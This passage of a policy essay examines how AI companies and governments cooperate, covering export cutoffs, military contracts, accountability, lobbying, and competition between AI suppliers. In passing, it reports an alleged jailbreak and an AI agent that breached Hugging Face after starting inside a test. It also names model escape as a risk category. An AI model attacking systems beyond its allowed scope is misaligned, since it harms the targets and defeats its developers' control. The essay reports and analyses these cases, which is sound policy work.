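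In return for joining, the EU got an informal assurance from American officials that it would not have to copy their chip export controls. This matters to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that produce advanced chips. But Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, had wanted guaranteed access to chips and models above all, and he did not get it, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how the administration picks the companies in its trusted partner program.

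Reiners thinks Europe's fear of a "kill switch" is overblown. He believes officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with the only tool they had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, would not start by shutting down its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive. But a host government deciding whether to build something cares mainly about the chance of another interruption, which may be harder to predict when orders are issued in haste than when they are meant to coerce.

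The next order could also have fewer drawbacks for the US government. In June, American customers lost access to the models too. If AI companies learn to check customers' nationality, the government could cut off only foreigners.

European businesses seem less worried than their governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most put performance first, and gives the example of partnerships that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google Cloud. Both signed in May, before the shutdown, so the deals are weak evidence of how businesses reacted to it. They do illustrate how much dependence Europe would have to undo. The EU estimates that it relies on outside providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

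### China's arrangement

The Chinese government has more ways to influence AI companies than the American government does, and some involve giving companies things they need. State-owned enterprises are investing in computing power, and the latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, according to The Cairo Review. Officials can also influence companies through Communist Party channels, security reviews and partnerships with state firms. A start-up that depends on state-built computing power can keep its private shareholders and its own products, but it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

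The companies still pursue their own interests. They compete with one another for engineers and customers, and they want foreign developers to build on their models. Beijing had to intervene to stop the sale of Manus to Meta. Even so, a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms in the Chinese economy.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American agencies use American models and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank quoted by Fried, writes that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Both assessments can be partly right, because the first is about what the companies are known to have done and the second is about what the Party could make them do. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring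 because military work can be kept secret.

China is preparing its own veto over AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

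Under these draft rules, a foreign government that wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a local data center would face the same kind of three-sided bargain as the UAE, but a government that had already downloaded an open model would not. The draft is narrower than the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using two models online. The draft's exemptions would help Chinese companies keep their foreign users and help the state spread Chinese technology, so it is hard to tell whether the companies' interests or the state's shaped them.

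### What weaker states can do

A weaker state can improve its terms by finding a substitute, even an inferior one. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a government and a free downloadable model is worth 70. If the government is cut off from the American model, it then loses 30 a year instead of 100, so it has less reason to accept bad terms.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the cheapest substitute. No government can recall a copy that a user already has. Reiners thinks that Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may be irresistible to Europeans because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. That would be awkward for the EU, which has only recently begun to share Washington's concerns about the security of Chinese technology. But a downloaded model becomes outdated, and its developer may not release the next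 one. Most of the chips needed to run it are also subject to the American veto.

In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build a rival to models like Mythos and Fable. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could ever compete with those models, and Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, points out that Europe lacks large data centers and enough electricity. Röttger seems to have the stronger case about frontier models for the next few years.

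A public or jointly built model that was less capable than the leading ones could still limit the damage if a country lost access to those. The UAE has developed two models, Jais and K2 Think, and offers its technology to countries that cannot build their own. A small country that relied on these models would depend on the UAE instead of the United States, though it might find it easier to keep two suppliers than one.

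Röttger would rather secure access through contracts tied to data-center investment and back them with trade threats. Dada makes a similar proposal in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75%. Dada wants Europe to reach 20% within five years by inviting American companies to build data centers there in return for access to their best models.

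Hosting a data center for an American company would give Germany something to withhold from the company, which would then have more reason to argue Germany's case in Washington. Washington could still order the company to switch off its models, so Germany would be better protected if the contract also let it run other models on the data center's chips after a cutoff. Without such a clause, Germany might be left with hardware it was not allowed to use.

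Countries could also pool their demand. Dada proposes a coalition that would combine Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Canadian, French and Norwegian energy. The EU and Canada are already looking for ways to cooperate. But each member could be tempted by a separate deal. The UAE's embassy lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as fellow participants in Pax Silica. Washington therefore already had the cooperation of countries with some of the strongest leverage before the EU joined and asked for guaranteed access.

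The EU has also declined to use its digital rules as a bargaining chip. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said of its talks with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Changes to those rules might be valuable to American companies, but a legislature that trades away its safety rules for access leaves its citizens less protected.

### Does cooperation at home sharpen rivalry abroad?

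When a company grows closer to its own government, other states may start to treat the company as part of that government. Iran came close to doing so in 2026. In March it fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, its armed forces named Stargate, an Abu Dhabi project involving OpenAI, as a target and published a map showing it beside an air base that American aircraft use. The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites, some perhaps underground, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

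Iran's threats are only modest evidence for the claim, because a country at war might attack valuable American property regardless of its owner's relations with Washington. The UAE campus was also part of an agreement between two governments from the start, and its location next to the base would have made it a tempting target anyway.

According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took both Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon and its engineers' work at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. Patell and Guest describe an earlier case, in which Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, although AlphaGo was a commercial research project.

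A company that refused to work with its government would therefore do little to reassure Beijing. But some kinds of cooperation probably alarm rivals more than others. China has much more reason for concern when a company helps an intelligence agency find weaknesses in Chinese networks than when it lets a civilian office test a model for safety. The Cairo Review warns of a spiral in which each government sees the other's ties to its companies as preparation for conflict and draws its own companies closer. Patell and Guest write that, in the worst case, a rival that expected American AI to threaten its survival might attack first, although the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely that is.

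*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) warns Europe that the American state depends so heavily on a few technology companies that its commitments may come to reflect their calculations. Europe has reason to fear the decisions of both companies and governments. Ukraine could not use Starlink over Crimea because a company refused, and Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of a government order.

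Outside checks might reduce the suspicion. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an American-led system for governing AI, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. Inspectors might be able to confirm that companies were following agreed safety rules, but checking classified work would be much harder. The Cairo Review predicts that any proposal to share defensive tools like Mythos with China would be politically toxic in Washington, and that the two governments are more likely to agree on narrower measures, such as how to communicate during an incident.

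## Who can hold the company and the government to account?

Voters, like foreign rivals, cannot see most of what a company and its government do together. The public learned much of what it knows about the military's terms for using Claude only because Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute. Their lawsuits put emails, a risk assessment and conflicting accounts of a December meeting into the court record. Outsiders know much less about the agreements that other companies reached without a public dispute.

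The central objection to cooperation is that it gives companies and governments less reason to expose each other's abuses, because a scandal hurts both partners. Suppose a company learns that an agency is using its model to track journalists. If the two were rivals, the company might win public support by saying so. As a partner, it would risk its contract, and people would ask why it had supplied the model. The agency has a similar reason to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in a product it chose.

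Other companies can still expose a competitor's misconduct, but they usually have no access to the classified network where an abuse takes place. Although the company and the government sometimes quarrel, the public cannot rely on this happening in time.

### How accountability gets lost

A partnership can divide responsibility so that nobody answers for the result. The military has used Claude on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the software contractor Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Suppose a strike on one such target hit the wrong building. The officer could truthfully say that the system recommended the target, Palantir that the model generated it, and Anthropic that it could not see the operation and a human made the decision. The commander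 remains legally responsible, but an investigator would have to work out which step failed, using records that belong to three organizations.

Secrecy can remove the evidence altogether. Späth and Molinero Junior point out that a government has to justify its secrets, usually by citing national security, while a company can routinely invoke commercial confidentiality. When the two work together, they can use whichever reason fits. When Tillipman wrote in March 2026, OpenAI had published extracts of its Pentagon agreement but not the full text, and had not disclosed the type of contract. The company said the terms referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, but nobody outside could check how the contract did this.

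Congress can demand documents that the public cannot. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House about such requests and work with it in handling them. As a result, a company that depends on government contracts may be reluctant to send Congress documents the White House wants to withhold.

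A government can also avoid its public duties by buying from a private supplier. American police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant for location data it bought from commercial brokers. With AI, an agency could buy judgments as well as data, such as a risk score for every traveler. The company supplying the scores would have no duty to hold hearings or answer freedom of information requests. The agency would still owe travelers some explanation, but it might not have the records to give one.

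The remaining danger is capture, which can run in either direction. Späth and Molinero Junior distinguish it from privatization, in which a company does the state's work but does not take over its decisions. They think privatization can lead to capture, because an agency that outsources comes to depend on its supplier, and the supplier gains political influence that it uses to win more work. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), an essay from a European free-market foundation, describes the state capturing companies whose technology has become critical.

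Nvidia and the Trump administration have each influenced the other. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. In November 2026, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back as chief executive. None of this proves a corrupt exchange, but a regulator may find it hard to be strict with a company when the president has just intervened on behalf of its chief executive.

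### When a company drafts its own rules

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

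Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal judge that an order against a model was justified. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have had to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

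Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. The table also includes the principles Amodei published on 30 November.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Outsiders who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed evaluators | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators embedded in companies |
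| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The government, under set conditions |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Bars new state obligations in the same areas | States may go further in most areas |

Without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits", as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put it. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports a broader complaint from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that developers could write and loosen their own safety standards.

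*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, accuses Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. It also quotes a more generous explanation from Bullock, that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit emergency powers because a president who disliked one AI company could easily abuse them. After the events of February and June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about this. Court review protects a company from capture by the executive. But the draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards. That omission did nothing to prevent the abuse of emergency powers, and it left the companies with more control over their own rules.

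Anthropic responded within two days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would change it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a longer reply in which Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which came from California law. He also said the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

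Amodei's principles went further. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wrote that complying with the law should not shield companies from liability.

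Drafting a bill is ordinary lobbying, and legislators often need technical help. Anthropic's draft would have let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which was stronger than many earlier proposals. This lobbying would become capture if Congress adopted the text without judging it independently. That risk grows with a company's political spending, and Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). After the draft leaked, critics could read it before it had a sponsor, and the company began to make concessions almost immediately. Legislators could allow the same scrutiny by publishing any draft a company sends them.

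### Government by contract

Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States is making military AI policy through contracts, which are inadequate for that purpose. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it whenever they both agree, whereas a statute follows public debate, applies to everyone and lasts until the legislature changes it.

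OpenAI's agreement changed after a few days of negotiation and a backlash from users and employees. Altman posted an amendment on X saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman doubts that this wording settles much, because it rules out only intentional use. If an agency asks for an analysis of foreign contacts and the model also produces profiles of Americans, the agency could say that it had not intended to surveil them.

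A company's legal options also depend on the type of contract. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon is using "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules and the usual law on contract disputes. Under these agreements, a company therefore has only the remedies it negotiated. If the developer supplies its model through a contractor such as Palantir, a separate commercial agreement may govern how the military uses it.

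Even an ordinary contract usually helps too late, because the government decides what "lawful" means when it acts, and the supplier generally has to keep working and seek money afterwards. The supplier may also be unable to withdraw. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until the administration had a replacement.

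Technical controls work faster because they can block a use before it happens. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety systems and could independently check that its limits were being followed. But in a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free of policy constraints "that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks which would prevail if OpenAI's system blocked a lawful use, and the published terms do not settle the question.

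Her criticism is strongest on matters that affect people outside the contract, such as surveillance and the use of lethal force. But it doesn't mean companies should drop their contractual limits until Congress acts, since those may be the only limits on uses the law doesn't cover. Contractual limits work better as a supplement to public rules, for example by requiring logs or adding tests suited to a particular model.

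### The East India Company

Britain had to learn how to control a private company that held public power. Singh and Reuel cite the East India Company's army and tax collecting as an early case of a company with state-like powers. The company began as a trading business with a royal charter in 1600, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal. For several years it took the taxes while the local ruler, the nawab, remained formally responsible for justice and public order. It kept collecting during the famine of 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the population had died.

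The British state had financial reasons not to examine the company's conduct too closely. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament took firmer action after the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general with a council of four, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers much of their correspondence from India. Ministers could now read about the company's decisions but had little power to change them. In Bengal, three of the four councillors outvoted Hastings, by then governor-general, for about two years.

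Pitt's India Act of 1784 put a Board of Control over the company, 19 years after the company was granted Bengal's revenue. Its members, who included senior ministers, could read the company's papers and direct its civil, military and revenue business. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Crown took over the company's rule in India in 1858, after a major rebellion and 93 years after the grant.

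Information alone had little effect until ministers could also give orders. From 1793 the company's charter also came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular occasion to investigate the company and change the charter's terms. In 1813, for example, Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India. An AI company's authority to do sensitive public work could expire in the same way, perhaps after two years instead of twenty.

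Unlike the East India Company, no AI company governs a territory. AI companies also operate largely within reach of their home government's courts and police, whereas letters between London and Calcutta took months. But the Board of Control still shows how narrow accountability can be, because it answered to a Parliament in London in which the people who paid the company's taxes had no vote. Foreigners whom an American agency watches with an American model are in a similar position, since they can't vote in American elections.

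### The case for working together

The act of 1784 worked better partly because ministers had people inside the company's business and access to its papers. Officials who regulate AI from a distance know mostly what companies choose to disclose. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that AI is now too intricate and changes too fast for oversight agencies to audit it meaningfully. Officials can learn more by cooperating with companies. The government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses early because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them, and its testers see models before the public does.

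Evaluators who work inside a company could learn still more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, although thezvi writes that the leading companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

An elected government is also more answerable than a company acting alone, because the public can vote it out but has no comparable way to replace an AI company's board. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Legal 500's *The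 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that Democrats have pledged intense oversight of Pentagon contracting.

This is a good argument for giving officials access, but officials can keep what they learn to themselves. If the NSA finds a serious flaw in a secret test and tells only the developer, the developer may fix it, but voters will not know whether either acted responsibly. Access improves public accountability only if officials must report to someone outside the partnership, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general.

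### When leaders need fewer people

Leaders are limited by elections and by their need for officials to carry out their orders, soldiers to enforce them and taxpayers to fund them, any of whom can resist. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that AGI could weaken this second limit. They build on the idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. AGI could make the state despotic through surveillance and control, or leave it too weak to govern if private actors gained more from AGI than it did.

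Governments can use AI to automate decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. A caseworker or police officer can apply a harsh rule leniently or object to an unjust order, but a model may do neither unless its developer has trained it to.

If AI reduces the number of people needed to carry out an illegal order, fewer people have the chance to stop it. Suppose an order requires 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that none of them does either is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 20 officials are needed, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. These figures are rough because real officials influence one another. Fear might silence all 1,000, or one refusal might lead to many more.

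A government would depend less on soldiers if autonomous weapons could replace many of them. It would also depend less on taxpayers if it could fund itself with revenue from a few AI companies, much as some oil-rich monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. No government is close to this point, since AI still needs chip factories, power stations and many skilled workers. But if leaders come to need fewer officials and soldiers, a refusal by an AI company or its staff becomes a more important check on them.

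A company's refusal works as a check when the company declines to do something itself, under terms it announced beforehand, and leaves the government free to find another supplier. Anthropic's two limits mostly fit this description. Musk's refusal over Crimea was closer to private rule, because Ukraine had no other supplier and nobody to appeal to. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but nobody could make him explain his decision to a body with the power to reverse it.

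A company's limits on how the government uses its AI can check the government's power, but they can amount to rule by the company if its competitors disappear. If only one model were good enough to run a country's air defenses, its developer's terms of use would in effect be national policy. The company should then have to let an outside body, perhaps a court that could act within hours, review its refusals. The government should also need that body's approval to override the company, so that the review protects both sides.

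### Remedies and their limits

Congress could decide what military AI may do, so that the limits don't depend on each supplier. In July 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell think Congress's efforts still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). Congress often uses the annual defense authorization bill to pass such rules, but the bill's future is uncertain.

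Even legislation that passes can fail to cover the cases it is needed for. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began inside a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A shutdown power would also do nothing to stop an agency from misusing a model that works as intended.

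Publishing contract terms would be easier than passing a law. An agency could redact operational details and still disclose the limits on use, who interprets them and what happens in a dispute. But a published promise to use a model lawfully means little if the agency keeps its interpretation of the law secret, so it would have to publish that interpretation too.

Congressional committees can see classified material and compel testimony, which makes them the strongest outside check on secret work. They tend to use these powers less when their majority belongs to the president's party. They also compete with one another. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

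Courts are much better at exposing a partnership that breaks down than one that runs smoothly, because they can act only when somebody sues. Anthropic could sue because the government had harmed it, but a company that is happy with its contract has no reason to sue, and the people whom the partnership harms may never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

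Auditors do not have to wait for a lawsuit, but they need to be independent of the companies they audit. University researchers may not be independent enough. According to Späth and Molinero Junior, Abdalla and Abdalla found in 2021 that most tenure-track computer science faculty at four major North American universities who disclosed their funding had received support from big technology companies. A public body could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that auditors would not lose clients for being strict. The audits in the Accord and Anthropic's draft bill cover only the companies, so somebody else would have to examine how agencies use the models. An inspector general with technical staff seems the best candidate.

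Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss. Anthropic's draft bill would protect them, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and other bills in Congress would too. These protections work less well when the employee's complaint is about the partnership between the company and the government itself. If an engineer tells the executive branch about a company's secret work for an agency, the report may go to the people who ordered the work. Engineers with security clearances also risk prosecution if they go to the press. They need a legal route to Congress or to an inspector general whom the agency cannot easily dismiss.

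Developers could also train models to obey the law instead of whoever is giving orders. Such a model might refuse to carry out the plan of the 20 officials in the earlier example. A model that refused only unlawful orders would seem to comply with Hegseth's memo, in which he objects to limits on lawful uses. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves it unclear whether training a model to refuse even unlawful orders could count as manipulation.

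A model trained to refuse illegal orders may struggle to identify them, because the law is often unclear and the model may see only a small part of an operation. An official could also tell it that a secret legal opinion permits the order. If the model accepts every such claim, the training achieves little, but if it decides hard legal questions itself, it takes over the work of judges. A more modest rule would have the model refuse flagrant violations, such as falsifying an election count, and send doubtful cases to a named official who must record a decision. Anyone who controls the model's weights could still retrain it to obey them, so outsiders would have to test the version the government uses.

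## What does cooperation do to competition between AI companies?

A competitor can check an AI company by offering its customers an alternative, which an auditor cannot do. When a government works closely with AI companies, it can help or hinder new companies entering the market, it changes how much leverage each company has over the government, and it can speed up or slow down the race to build more capable models. The same arrangement can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. For example, a government that buys from eight companies instead of one gives more of them a chance, but it can also more easily ignore a supplier that objects to how officials use its model.

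### Who gets in

The US government is becoming a large AI customer. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential spending.

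Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value, but 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts, which Denford and colleagues take as a sign of a healthy market. The market is probably healthier for companies that build on AI than for companies that make frontier models, because a small firm can adapt an existing model for one agency but cannot afford to train its own. Agencies also awarded a significant number of contracts without competition, probably because officials thought only one firm could do the work.

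A company with a security clearance can sell to the military while its competitors wait for theirs. That advantage has shrunk since the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. Newer entrants say the Pentagon now brings companies onto its secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Reflection AI, one of these entrants, got a classified deal before it had released a model. But Reflection had raised $2 billion, and its backers include Nvidia and a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. These connections may not have influenced the deal, but a start-up without them can't assume it would be treated the same way.

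Civilian agencies have grown used to a few products that cost them almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to the executive branch for $1 per agency, and Google charged 47 cents. Garland (2026), a procurement lawyer, writes in *The coming AI reckoning* that 3.4 million government users had access to AI through such deals by May 2026. Garland expects prices to rise once agencies find it hard to leave. A start-up can match a $1 price only if its investors will accept years of losses.

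Lists of trusted partners favor insiders too. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were ones the government had approved, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A security firm on such a list could build products around a model before its competitors had tried it.

Computing power is probably the highest barrier to catching up with the leading AI companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars, which almost no company can afford. Belfield proposes letting companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept government oversight. The rule would apply only to the largest training runs, so it wouldn't affect most start-ups. But officials would gain influence over any company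 about to catch up with the leaders, and the leaders would have a reason to lobby those officials.

### How close the substitutes are

Being an insider is worth less if outsiders can download a model that is nearly as good. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index of AI progress, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Mozilla used a different measure and put the gap at about 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The true gap may be larger, because companies may reach these scores with private models first.

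Few users can run the best open models on their own machines. Mozilla's suggested setup for an earlier Kimi model needs at least 64 specialized chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores well below the leading models. Most users therefore rent access from a cloud company, which lowers the cost of entry but leaves them dependent on a supplier.

The government can also take away a substitute. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so a ban would nearly double the insiders' lead over the best open model American companies could legally use. Federal agencies might not be able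 to use even American open models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia have objected that a proposed federal contract clause could exclude open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

### What a second supplier does to leverage

Suppose again that a model is worth 100 a year to a government. If the developer refuses to supply it, the government loses 100 a year when no other model exists, but only 5 when a competitor offers one worth 95. Competition therefore protects the state from a supplier that wants to overcharge it or dictate its policy.

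Competition also weakens a company that refuses some uses on principle. Suppose the first company bans a kind of surveillance, and the ban lowers its model's value to the government from 100 to 92. The government will accept the ban if it has no alternative, but it will switch if another company offers a model worth 95 without the ban.

The cost of switching gives the company some protection. Suppose switching costs the government 10 to move its systems plus 5 a year, while accepting the ban costs 8 a year. Switching then costs more over three years (25 versus 24) but less over four (30 versus 32), so the government will keep the supplier if it plans only three years ahead and leave if it plans four years ahead.

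The Pentagon behaved much like the government that leaves its supplier. Many staff members thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after Trump's order. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying it had found "multiple different providers" after one partner would not work on its terms. The next switch should be faster, because the other suppliers are already on the classified networks.

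Some limits can survive competition. In the example, the government would accept a ban that cost it less than 5 a year even if switching were free. One of the companies that signed with the Pentagon in May reportedly got a clause requiring human oversight when its AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The Pentagon may have agreed because it already planned to have that oversight.

Substitutes also weaken safety limits outside government. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to @IT, it instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. The substitute helped a victim in that case, but an attacker could have made the same switch.

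### Refusing together

Companies could restore their leverage by refusing together. If both companies in the example impose the same ban, the government has to choose between models worth 92 and 87, so it will accept the ban and stay with the first company. The best model available elsewhere still limits what the two can demand. If the government could download an unrestricted model worth 85, it would accept a joint ban that lowered the value of the first company's model by 8 but reject one that lowered it by 20.

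An agreement like this could well be illegal. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the lawyers had violated antitrust law, even though their customer was a government and better pay might have improved their clients' defense. AI companies that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance would have a better argument, because they would not be asking for more money. A court might compare their refusal to a political boycott, which the Constitution sometimes protects, but few companies would want to rely on that.

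Each company can still legally refuse on its own, and its competitors can read its published policy and copy it. Employees can push several companies in the same direction, though they don't always succeed. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to reject classified work in the same week that the Pentagon announced its deal with Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

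Joint refusal also has a problem that changing antitrust law would not solve. The suppliers' joint limits would in effect be national policy, as would the terms of a company without competitors.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026 several company leaders said they wanted to slow AI development. Anthropic called for a slowdown or suspension in early June, and Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research.

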